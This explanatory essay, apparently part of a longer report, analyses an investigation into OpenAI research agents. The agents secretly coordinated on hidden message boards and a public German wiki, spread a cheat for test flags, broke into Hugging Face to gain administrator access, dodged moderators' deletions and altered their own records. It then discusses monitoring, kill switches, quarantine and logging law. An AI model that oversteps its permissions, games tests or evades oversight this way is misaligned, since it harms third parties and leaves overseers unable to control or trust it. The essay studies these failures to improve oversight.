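The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six close to ones METR had already published and one added at OpenAI's request. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who objects that groups such as METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access. The investigators took no payment, but they used free computing credits that they estimated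 were worth about $400,000.

They needed the credits because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The copies reading the transcripts made errors that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend on a model's interpretation. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records, though the changes the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

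### How fast the board filled

An agent with an impossible task opened the main board at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July by asking for ideas. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part.

On the board, 53 agents posted in the first three hours and only 23 more in the next three. If agents had been recruiting one another, the equations for copying would predict accelerating growth at first. The slowdown fits a shared store better, since any agent that looked in the right place found the whole board at once. Later surges came when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The board's growth therefore partly reflects how many agents OpenAI had running, and it does not provide a reproduction number. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never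 joined. It found that an agent was more likely to take part if its task was hard and if it had more room to reason.

The attack on Hugging Face spread through a group that already existed. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private files. At that point, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. Then another agent reproduced the result and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly. Less than 12 hours after the first success, most of the board's messages were about the attack.

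Wijk and colleagues used a model to identify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn how the test would score them, 25 had received an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Agents could give several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely. But the results suggest that most agents joined because a shared discovery looked useful for their own task, and that fewer joined because another agent told them to.

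Some agents were still influenced by what other agents did. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Google DeepMind's theorem-proving experiment, about a quarter of the agents had objected to the cheating. A search of all the OpenAI transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried. Some didn't think it was their job, and others saw no way to do it. The two groups differed in models, tasks and instructions, so it is unclear how much a reporting channel would have helped.

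The clearest example of one agent learning from another is minor. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing of the first, and it slowly attracted messages. About eight hours after that, a third agent set up a mailbox, and within about seven minutes a fourth had inspected it and copied the design. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. It would have been hard to tell the copy from the independent inventions using the board alone, but the investigators also had the agents' transcripts, which showed what each had seen beforehand.

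### Successors and assignments

Each agent's run ended when it had used up its limited budget of work, but another agent could continue the project. About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent its notes to the new agent, reasoning that it "can take over research". The new agent learned from the notes that the founder had already inspected one part of the system, so it did not inspect that part again.

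The successor then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from the successor, directly or through other agents. By a rough estimate, it sent about 20% of all the assignments on the board on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. The successor was not one of the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. Removing only this agent would probably not have stopped the group.

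Some agents recruited others that were close to the end of their budgets, persuading them to try experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but would give the group information. In one early case, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash its own run, and then went silent. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Soltoggio and colleagues had hoped for this benefit, that no unit would need to repeat another's serious mistake. But that evening, several volunteers fell silent in the same kind of experiment before another warning appeared.

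The agents also agreed on ways to stop one another. When one agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, it asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would have involved manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with its plan.

At first, anyone who could write to the board could use any name. An operator who knew about the board could have posted a stop order under a trusted coordinator's name, although nobody knows whether the agents would have obeyed. Forging such an order became harder on 13 July, when an agent accidentally impersonated another and some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. They had invented the signatures to clear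 up their own confusion, but these would also have exposed a forged order from the operator. But at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

### Did the group improve?

The most striking evidence of fast improvement comes from the board's first night. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that let them work out the flag for every ExploitGym task without solving the task. One agent suggested the method within an hour of the board's opening, and another later confirmed it on its own task. Submitting a flag obtained this way would have earned an agent full marks.

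But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. They had taken this idea from the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, but OpenAI did not run such a check. The agents spread this mistaken belief through the board along with the cheat. The founder passed the belief on to its successor, and agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag in case this disqualified them. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive the supposed check.

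This mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could try the cheat, see its score and tell the others. Some agents partly got around this by arranging for information about the scorer to reach the board after their runs had ended. One of these messages contained the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

An agent working alone could have gained nothing from such an experiment, because it would have stopped running before the result arrived. This is the best support for Wijk and colleagues' claim that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their other examples include shared tools and modified copies of many of the programs that agents had to attack, but they say they would need further experiments to judge how hard these were to achieve.

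There is no evidence that any of this work improved the agents' results. The investigators found that by 13 July the agents still had no general way to get past the check they imagined. Many runs also stopped suddenly in the early hours of 12 July, probably before the agents had submitted anything. The report gives no scores, so it is unknown whether agents on the board did better or worse than others. OpenAI lists one challenge that agents solved in the intended way on 19 July, but this does not establish that sharing helped them.

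The group made faster progress against Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. One likely reason is that they got feedback sooner. An attempt to get into a server usually works or fails at once, so agents could share what worked within minutes, whereas they got no feedback from the scorer while they were still running. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this speed came from sharing.

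More agents also meant more guesses, and not all of them were good. The board helped the agents correct some errors but led them to act on others. When the agents' working environments began to restart unexpectedly, one agent blamed a lack of memory. Others reported restarts without any shortage of memory, and the group dropped the theory. One forecast of the next restarts' timing soon turned out to be wrong. But another agent later made a similar forecast and persuaded others to rush their experiments before a wave of restarts that did not come.

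### What the agents brought from training

The rebuild of 6 July erased every message on the old board, removed the shared login and closed the known routes to administrator access. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the first agents in the investigators' data began work at about 21:00. By 16:01 the next day, agents had begun to leave messages again, this time in the names of folders instead of the contents of files.

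The agents behind the new board could not have learned this from the old messages, which no longer existed. OpenAI says these agents had been trained while the old board was in use. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly the same during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

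OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and that they carried this habit over to unapproved channels. In rare cases, agents used such channels during training, which then reinforced the behaviour. This learning is stored in the models' weights, so deleting a message board does not remove it.

The founder of the main July board does not seem to have remembered an earlier board. It noticed that it could create folders in the software service and spent hours testing what this allowed. Seven hours later it concluded that its task was impossible. By then it had seen that many other agents were using the service and worked out that they might read the folder names. It did not know that agents had already started another board that day. Training may therefore have made it more inclined to look for other agents without teaching it where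 to find them.

It is uncertain how much training contributed to the behaviour. Two boards appeared within hours of each other, so the behaviour was not a fluke, but the agents were also under the same pressure as before, with impossible tasks and a service that many of them could write to. In Wang and colleagues' replication, stuck agents from another company also used a message board, although a file gave its location. OpenAI could test the effect of training by giving the same tasks to versions of its model from before and after the first board existed. Outside researchers cannot run this test because OpenAI does not give them access to the model.

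Lessons could also survive in files. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the software service and used it to regain administrator access. These agents needed only access to the stored material, not the earlier agents' training. To remove everything the first group had learned, OpenAI would have had to deal with both the weights and the files.

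OpenAI also had to find all the copies. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version that was still in light use. In theory an operator can overwrite everything, but these responders needed more than a week to list all the copies.

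The events of 12 July suggest that a partial shutdown can reduce agents' activity without ending an attack. At about 01:30, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped together, for reasons the investigators could not establish. All eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity fell considerably, but the remaining agents carried on, and on 13 July they gained administrator access to the rebuilt software service. Because ordinary participants stopped along with the coordinators, it is impossible to tell which group's absence caused the drop in activity.

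### Why the warnings did not lead to action

People at OpenAI had seen the message board before July. A team noticed an agent using it in late May, but OpenAI's report does not describe any response. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the software service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

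After the outage of 4 July, responders found the administrator account and the unauthorised programs that agents had installed. They treated the problem as a break-in, repaired the service and reported the flaw to its maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

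So OpenAI had measurements but, in the language of control theory, no way to work out the state of the group from them. Each signal could have a more ordinary explanation. A network scan is not very surprising in a hacking test, and an overloaded service might just have a fault. Somebody had to suspect that agents in separate runs were combining their discoveries to see what the signals had in common. The repair after the outage was a reasonable response to a security flaw, but it did not address what the agents had learned to do.

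The amount of data was another obstacle. By 20 July, the part of the service that contained the main board held about 20 million entries, too many for anyone to read, and only about 63,000 of them (0.3%) were individual messages. However, the investigators roughly estimated that less than 5% of the entries other than messages and files looked like ordinary use, so a person who checked a few dozen of these at random would almost certainly have seen that something was wrong.

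The agents began leaving messages again on 8 July, about 60 hours before they obtained the first private files from Hugging Face, so a daily check would have given OpenAI at least two chances to find the board. OpenAI says that the automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company is judging the system on an incident it already understands.

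The link with Hugging Face took even longer to find. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The alert two days later concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's systems, with no obvious connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The two companies realized only then, a week after the attack had ended, that they might both be investigating it.

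### The German wiki

While some agents were writing notes inside OpenAI's network, others were writing them in public. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the findings of four outside researchers known as the Nightingale collective. From 24 May, agents posted on DSEWiki, a largely abandoned German website for programmers that anyone could edit. They were apparently working on timed web research tasks, and left answers there so that other agents could finish in time.

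*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), an Ars Technica article, reports that the agents posted on the wiki over six weeks under 3,700 names they had chosen. The number of agents may have been higher or lower, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. According to Nolan, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think the wiki agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, because the wiki agents had permission to use the web.

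Deleting their messages did not stop this group either. A moderator cleaned up the site on 2 June, but two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits within a week. On 19 June, they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began saving copies under titles starting with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last, and told others where to look.

Agents on both boards started their messages with "zz", but this is weak evidence that the habit spread from one group to the other, because each group had a good reason to invent it. The July agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so messages that began with "zz" appeared at the top. The founder may also have picked up the idea from an entry it had seen in the service.

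It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure website. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the site during training, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The agents may instead have searched for sites that used the same outdated wiki software, knowing they could edit them despite restrictions on their web access. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking a new copy of the model, without web access, where it would leave a message.

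Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and resumed only briefly on 1 and 2 July. The Nightingale researchers took this as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI knew about one message board five days before the alert of 27 June, when responders found another and let the test continue. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki. Reuters reported the episode in September, citing unnamed insiders who said that officials had known for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed it only after that report.

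The outside researchers had gone looking for AI agents on the internet after the Hugging Face attack. They asked another company's model what kinds of website the agents might be able to write to, and checked its suggestions. Because the wiki was public, they could read the messages months later without OpenAI's help. They could not see the agents' reasoning or instructions, so they know much less about why these agents acted this way than Wijk and colleagues know about the July group.

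Volunteers soon joined the search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how they searched other websites for the agents' odd names and phrases they often used. They reported likely traces on at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, many of them unconfirmed, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company had been running the agents.

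## Practice: what operators of networks can log, limit and stop

Engineers ran roads, power grids and telephone networks through a limited number of sensors and switches long before AI agents existed. Researchers now propose replacing some of the fixed rules in such networks with controllers that learn from one another. The network operators would then have much the same problems as companies that run language-model agents.

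### Traffic lights that learn

*Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) argues for such controllers in roads, electricity and water. Its main example is a city in which every junction has its own controller, which learns by trial and error. Each controller receives data on the queues, arriving vehicles and waiting times at its own junction, and may also receive the current signals at neighbouring ones. It can switch the lights or extend a green phase, and it is rewarded for keeping queues and waits short.

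Controllers at neighbouring junctions send each other the parameters of their neural networks, not their traffic records. Each controller can then take a weighted average of its own parameters and those it receives, so the controllers learn from one another without a central server.

Operators in a control room could log the signals, the queues and every exchange of parameters, but they would have trouble finding out where a new behaviour began. Suppose the junctions along a street exchange parameters once an hour, and each junction's new value is half its own old value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Training at one junction then changes a parameter by 1. After ten exchanges, only about 0.18 of that change remains at the junction, and the rest is spread over the ten junctions on either side. If several junctions have been training in the meantime, an operator cannot work out the source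 from the present parameters, and would need a log of every exchange and every training update.

Finding the source would not tell an operator whether the habit was good for the city. Suppose a junction lengthens its green phase and its queue falls by 20 cars. The next junction can clear only 5 of them, so its queue grows by 15 and blocks a side street, where 12 more cars wait. The first controller earns a higher reward although the city has 7 more cars waiting. Working out which agent's actions caused a result is called credit assignment, and Ding and Pournaras consider it one of the two main obstacles to using such systems, along with limited communication. A control room that receives all the queue lengths has an advantage over any single junction because its operators can see both the gain and the losses.

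Most researchers take advantage of this by training such controllers centrally and then letting them act locally. Ding and Pournaras want controllers to keep learning while in use, so that they can adapt when an accident changes the traffic. They propose a research agenda and do not report any city where controllers do this.

They also argue that a city without a central controller is more robust, because the other junctions can carry on when one fails. But without a central controller, an operator has no single policy to replace when controllers learn bad behaviour. Restoring last week's policy at one junction may not restore last week's traffic, because neighbouring junctions have since adapted to the newer policy. The operator also cannot just turn the controllers off, because the junctions still have traffic to manage. Ding and Pournaras suggest that controllers should switch to conservative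 behaviour when learning or communication becomes unreliable. At a junction, this could be a fixed timetable for the lights.

### Routers, grids and railways

*A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2025) describes an older example from computer networks, in simulations first presented in 2001. Each router chose an outgoing link at random, with probabilities it adjusted as it worked. When a data packet reached its destination, every router received the same reward, which was higher for shorter journeys. The routers needed no map of the network and sent each other no other information.

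In a network of three routers, the fastest route from A to C was through B. Router A first learned to avoid B, because B was still sending half of the packets bound for C the wrong way. Once B had learned to forward them correctly, A began routing through B. An operator who watched only A would have seen it reverse its policy for no apparent reason.

The shared reward mattered because routers that each look for the quickest path can slow everyone down. In one network, six packets split evenly between two equally good routes each had a travel time of 83 units. Adding a shortcut raised that to 92 if every packet took the route that was quickest for itself. Tao and colleagues report that their routers learned to avoid choices that were good for one router but bad for the group.

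They could also steer all the routers at once through the reward. When they subtracted 100 from it each time a packet travelled in a loop, the routers learned much faster, even though most of them had not helped cause the loop. An engineer could read what the routers had learned, because each policy was a table with one number for each destination and link, whereas a modern neural network would be harder to read.

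AI4REALNET, a European research project, works on AI that advises control room staff or acts under their supervision in power grids, railways and air traffic. It uses simulators of all three networks. In a simulator, developers can expose an agent to thousands of breakdowns without disrupting a real network, then freeze its policy and test the version that will go into service. Tao and colleagues' routers learned while traffic was flowing, but only in simulation. If an agent did the same on a real grid, the operator would have to repeat the tests as its policy changed.

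### Separate networks and stores

Companies that run language-model agents can usually stop one without causing an accident, and they can prevent many agents from reaching each other. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company changed its research systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company removed shared services that agents might exploit, reduced permanent access rights and required stronger isolation for programs that models write. It also added network controls that should prevent an agent that breaks into one service from reaching the internet or other internal networks.

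TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September through a flaw in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. In October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

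In its August post, OpenAI had also said it was investing in using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously and look for gaps. This is sensible, since a list of blocked routes covers only the ones somebody has thought of. But the testing model may overlook the same gaps as the engineers, and a different model in training may find them.

Complete separation also prevents agents from sharing anything useful. An operator can instead control reading and writing separately. For example, agents could read an approved library of skills but send their own discoveries to a second store, where no working agent can read them until somebody has checked them.

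### A record of who proposed what

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FedSkillGit*, built a system of this kind for organisations that want to improve a shared skill without showing one another their data. It borrows from Git, the program that software developers use to track changes. In the main experiment there were ten clients, each with its own tasks, and three of them took part in each round. A round has these steps:

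1. Each participating client's agent attempts its tasks with the current skill. A second agent studies the attempts and proposes a limited number of edits, each of which adds a rule or replaces one. It also summarises the failures it saw.
2. A third agent replaces private details with placeholders, and a fourth checks the result against a list of the client's private values.
3. The server removes duplicates and merges the edits into a candidate version. It adds the summaries to a record of earlier failures and rejected ideas.
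4. All ten clients test the candidate on tasks they have set aside and report only their success rates. The server publishes the candidate if the combined score is at least as high as the current version's, and otherwise keeps the old version.

Only the agents that propose and merge edits read the record of failures. The agents that do the work never see it, so an unchecked lesson can influence a proposed edit but cannot go straight into another client's work.

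Across three models and three sets of tasks, the shared skill scored 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points higher than skills that clients developed alone, and 4.3 points higher on average. The median result was 0.8 points below that of a system that pooled all the data. Lan and colleagues also report an advantage of "up to 22%" over the strongest alternative, but that figure is relative, and the absolute difference was about 7 points. When the same proportion of clients took part in each round, the system reached its last accepted version after five rounds with ten clients and after nine with a hundred. Later rounds were less productive because the remaining failures were the ones on which clients disagreed.

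Lan and colleagues say that the server can trace each accepted change to the original proposal, so an operator who discovers a bad rule can find out which client suggested it. This would be difficult if every client sent in a complete rewritten document. But the server never receives the run that led to the proposal, and the privacy filter removes names and other details that an investigator might need. The filter raised the share of proposals that passed the privacy check at the first attempt from 33% to 81%. A full investigation would require the client to keep its own records and be willing to share them.

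The publication test is also less strict than it looks. Suppose the clients have 200 test tasks between them and the current version succeeds on 78%. If the test results are independent, a candidate whose true success rate is one percentage point lower will still score at least as well about 40% of the time. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A more serious weakness is that the clients report only success rates, so the delivery robots' shortcut past the school gate would pass because it saves six minutes.

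### A record of who used it

Provenance also includes which agents took up a skill. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects part of this record. Before a task, a separate agent searches the library and chooses a few skills to show the agent that will do the work. Afterwards, the system divides the run into subtasks. For each one, it records whether there was objective evidence of success, which parts of the skill the agent used, and whether the result was due to a skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment.

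The library can change only when a subtask succeeds and produces a reusable discovery. The system groups discoveries that support the same change, then edits an existing skill as little as possible or writes a new one. A run that succeeded for an unrelated reason should therefore not change the skill.

Liu and colleagues tested this with three models on two sets of difficult programming tasks. Agents with a skill library that started empty and grew during the test scored 0.9 to 2.7 points higher overall than agents without skills. Two other methods, which lacked this assessment, lowered the scores of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

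More skills did not always help. On the hardest tasks in one set, giving agents the whole growing library produced average gains of 3.3 points on some tasks and losses of 6.7 on others. When the system chose which skills to show, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points, so the library had no net effect. The largest improvements came from a frozen library that the system had built from earlier runs on similar tasks, which raised the three models' scores by 7.8, 5.8 and 1.4 points. The frozen library drew on more experience, so comparing it with the growing ones isn't fair. Still, an operator can gain a good deal from shared skills without letting them change while the agents are in use.

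The rule that only successes count has two weaknesses. If the test accepts a cheat, as Google DeepMind's proof checker did, the cheat counts as a success. And an agent that learns by failing that a procedure is dangerous cannot add a warning to the library, because the system keeps failures only for diagnosis. FedSkillGit, by contrast, passes failures on to the agents that write proposals. If the two systems were combined, an operator could see who proposed a rule, what had already gone wrong with it and which agents had used it.

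### Reviewing and releasing in stages

People cannot read every change that agents propose in a large fleet. If 1,000 agents each propose one change a day and each change takes five minutes to check, the operator needs more than ten full-time reviewers. An operator can reduce this work by limiting the size of each change and removing duplicates, as Lan and colleagues do. It can also reserve human review for changes that affect permissions, safety checks or what agents may write.

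In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

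An operator can catch some of the problems a review misses by releasing a change to a few agents first. Suppose 100 agents out of 10,000 receive a new skill and each uses it once. If the skill fails in one use out of 50, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the trial is 87%. If it fails in one use out of 10,000, the chance is only 1%, and the operator will probably learn of the problem only after the full release. The agents in the trial must also use a separate store, or they may pass the new behaviour to the rest before the trial ends. If the operator chooses the trial group at random, the other agents serve as a comparison group. Researchers had no such group when Moltbook changed its instructions for everyone at once.

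### Rollback and quarantine

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. If the whole library has a single version number, an operator who finds that a bad rule entered ten days ago has to discard ten days of everyone's improvements. The operator can withdraw just that rule if each edit is recorded separately and later edits don't depend on it. FedSkillGit makes this harder when it merges several clients' proposals into one shared rule, because the operator has to decide which part to withdraw.

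Weights can't be edited that precisely, so an operator may have to quarantine a suspect model. Until the investigation is over, no new job should load that version and no learner should train on its outputs. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that harmless-looking data can pass on a trait, so the quarantine also has to cover data the model produced before anyone suspected it. The operator can find this data only if each record includes the model version that produced it.

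An operator can also quarantine newly trained weights before release, keeping them out of the fleet until they pass the same tests as the old ones, and compare the two on tasks unrelated to the latest training. The operator might still miss an odd trait, but quarantine would keep it in one model while people look for it.

### Noticing and halting

Operators can only roll back or quarantine what they have noticed. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent call. If they can't establish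 within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In early July, before this rule existed, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests once it had repaired the software service that held the agents' message board. Following the rule could take a lot of staff time. If 100,000 jobs run each day and one in 1,000 sets off a false urgent alarm, the teams will have 100 false alarms to check each day, which could take up to 50 hours. The larger investigators are meant to filter out most false alarms first, but the teams will never see any real breach that is filtered out with them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

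In August, the full monitoring covered training and tests in which models at or above a certain capability used tools, and all tool use by the model Astra. By November, it covered most internal and external uses, including all internal tool use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI also tested a new monitor for long-running agents by repeating internal tasks on which a model had previously misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had logged in to the same user's other machines without a good reason and had tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. This may well be minor for one agent working alone, but in a population, an agent that reaches another user's machine adds a link to the contact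 network that is missing from the operator's map.

*Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI built to halt jobs. The system connects all the research work in which models produce output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system stops a job. The monitoring system or a person marks the job as stopped. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of looking them up at every request. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

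An agent can't plan its next step without model output, but a program it has already started on another machine might keep running, and the agent's notes stay where it left them. Control Room also covers only models on OpenAI's own research systems. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November post on its safeguards from training to public release, treats halting as one of several layers, alongside isolation, alignment tests and monitoring.

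### The delay before anybody notices

The simplest way to compare an operator's response with the speed of spread is to count doublings. If the number of adopters doubles every $T$ hours, then after a delay of $d$ hours one adopter has become

$$n=2^{d/T}.$$

| Delay | Doubling every day | Doubling every hour | Doubling every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 1.0003 | 1.007 | 1.04 |
| 30 minutes | 1.01 | 1.4 | 8 |
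| 1 hour | 1.03 | 2 | 64 |
| 10 hours | 1.3 | 1,024 | more than any real population |

If the number of agents that have adopted a behaviour doubles every hour, starting from one, and the monitoring finds nothing for ten hours, there will be 1,024 adopters by then. If OpenAI's alert and the teams' response each take the full 30 minutes, there will be 2,048. The halt itself takes 35 seconds, which adds about 14. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate, but this would prevent only those 14 adoptions, whereas noticing the behaviour an hour earlier would halve the total. The 30-minute target does not cover the first ten hours, because it starts only once the monitoring has found the activity.

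In the September escape, however, detection was faster than shutdown. Monitoring raised the alarm in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Nothing was spreading from agent to agent in that case. If something had been spreading and doubling every hour, one adopter would have become 1.2 by the alarm and 6.7 by the end. A switch's reliability matters much more than its speed. Suppose a 35-second switch fails one time in ten, and each failure adds a delay of two and a half hours. At the same doubling rate, it would allow as much spread on average as a switch that always took about 33 minutes. Control Room's refusal of all requests when it breaks down is therefore probably a more important improvement than its speed.

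The formula assumes there are always plenty of agents left to reach. In a population of 1,000, the logistic equation gives about 506 adopters after ten hours instead of 1,024.

It also fails for a shared store, where growth is fastest at the start. If agents read the store once an hour on average, as in the earlier example, about 39% of them have adopted a new entry after 30 minutes. An alert that meets OpenAI's target would come too late for more than a third of the agents, even if the monitoring noticed the entry at once. For a store, delaying new entries makes more sense than speeding up the response. If no agent can read a new entry for its first hour, the operator has time to notice it and decide what to do before any agent adopts it. The agents then learn everything an hour later, which matters little for most skills but could matter a lot for a warning.

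### Logs and oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, so a city with traffic lights that learn might well have to comply. Railways and aviation mostly come under their own safety laws.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those that help people recognise a risk or a substantial change to the system. Organisations that use such a system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. For traffic lights, a safe state would be something like the fixed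 timetable, because switching off the signals at every junction would be dangerous.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as traffic and electricity, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

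The Act allows for systems that go on learning. Changes that the provider planned in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This rule would suit a junction that adjusts its own timing within fixed limits. It fits collective learning less well, because a provider can hardly plan for a habit that its system will pick up from another company's agents.

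Many of the agents discussed so far would fall outside both articles. The Act does not class a general coding assistant as high-risk merely because it is capable, and it exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market. OpenAI's agents in July were in an internal test, so these duties would probably not have applied to them even in Europe.

Where the duties do apply, they apply to individual systems. Suppose three companies run delivery robots in the same city, and all the robots can leave notes on a public map. One company's robot posts the shortcut past the school, and robots from the other two adopt it. Each company could have complete logs of its own robots and still not know where the shortcut came from. To trace it, the companies would have to record a shared identifier for each note and combine their logs, and neither article requires them to do so.

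Stopping the spread has the same difficulty. Suppose each robot that uses the shortcut passes it on to 2.4 others on average, each company runs a third of the robots, and the robots learn equally from all three fleets. If one company stops its robots, the reproduction number falls to 1.6 and the shortcut keeps spreading in the other two fleets. The number falls below one, to 0.8, only if a second company also stops its robots. Even if every company has the stop control that Article 14 requires, someone still has to get two of them to use it at the same time.
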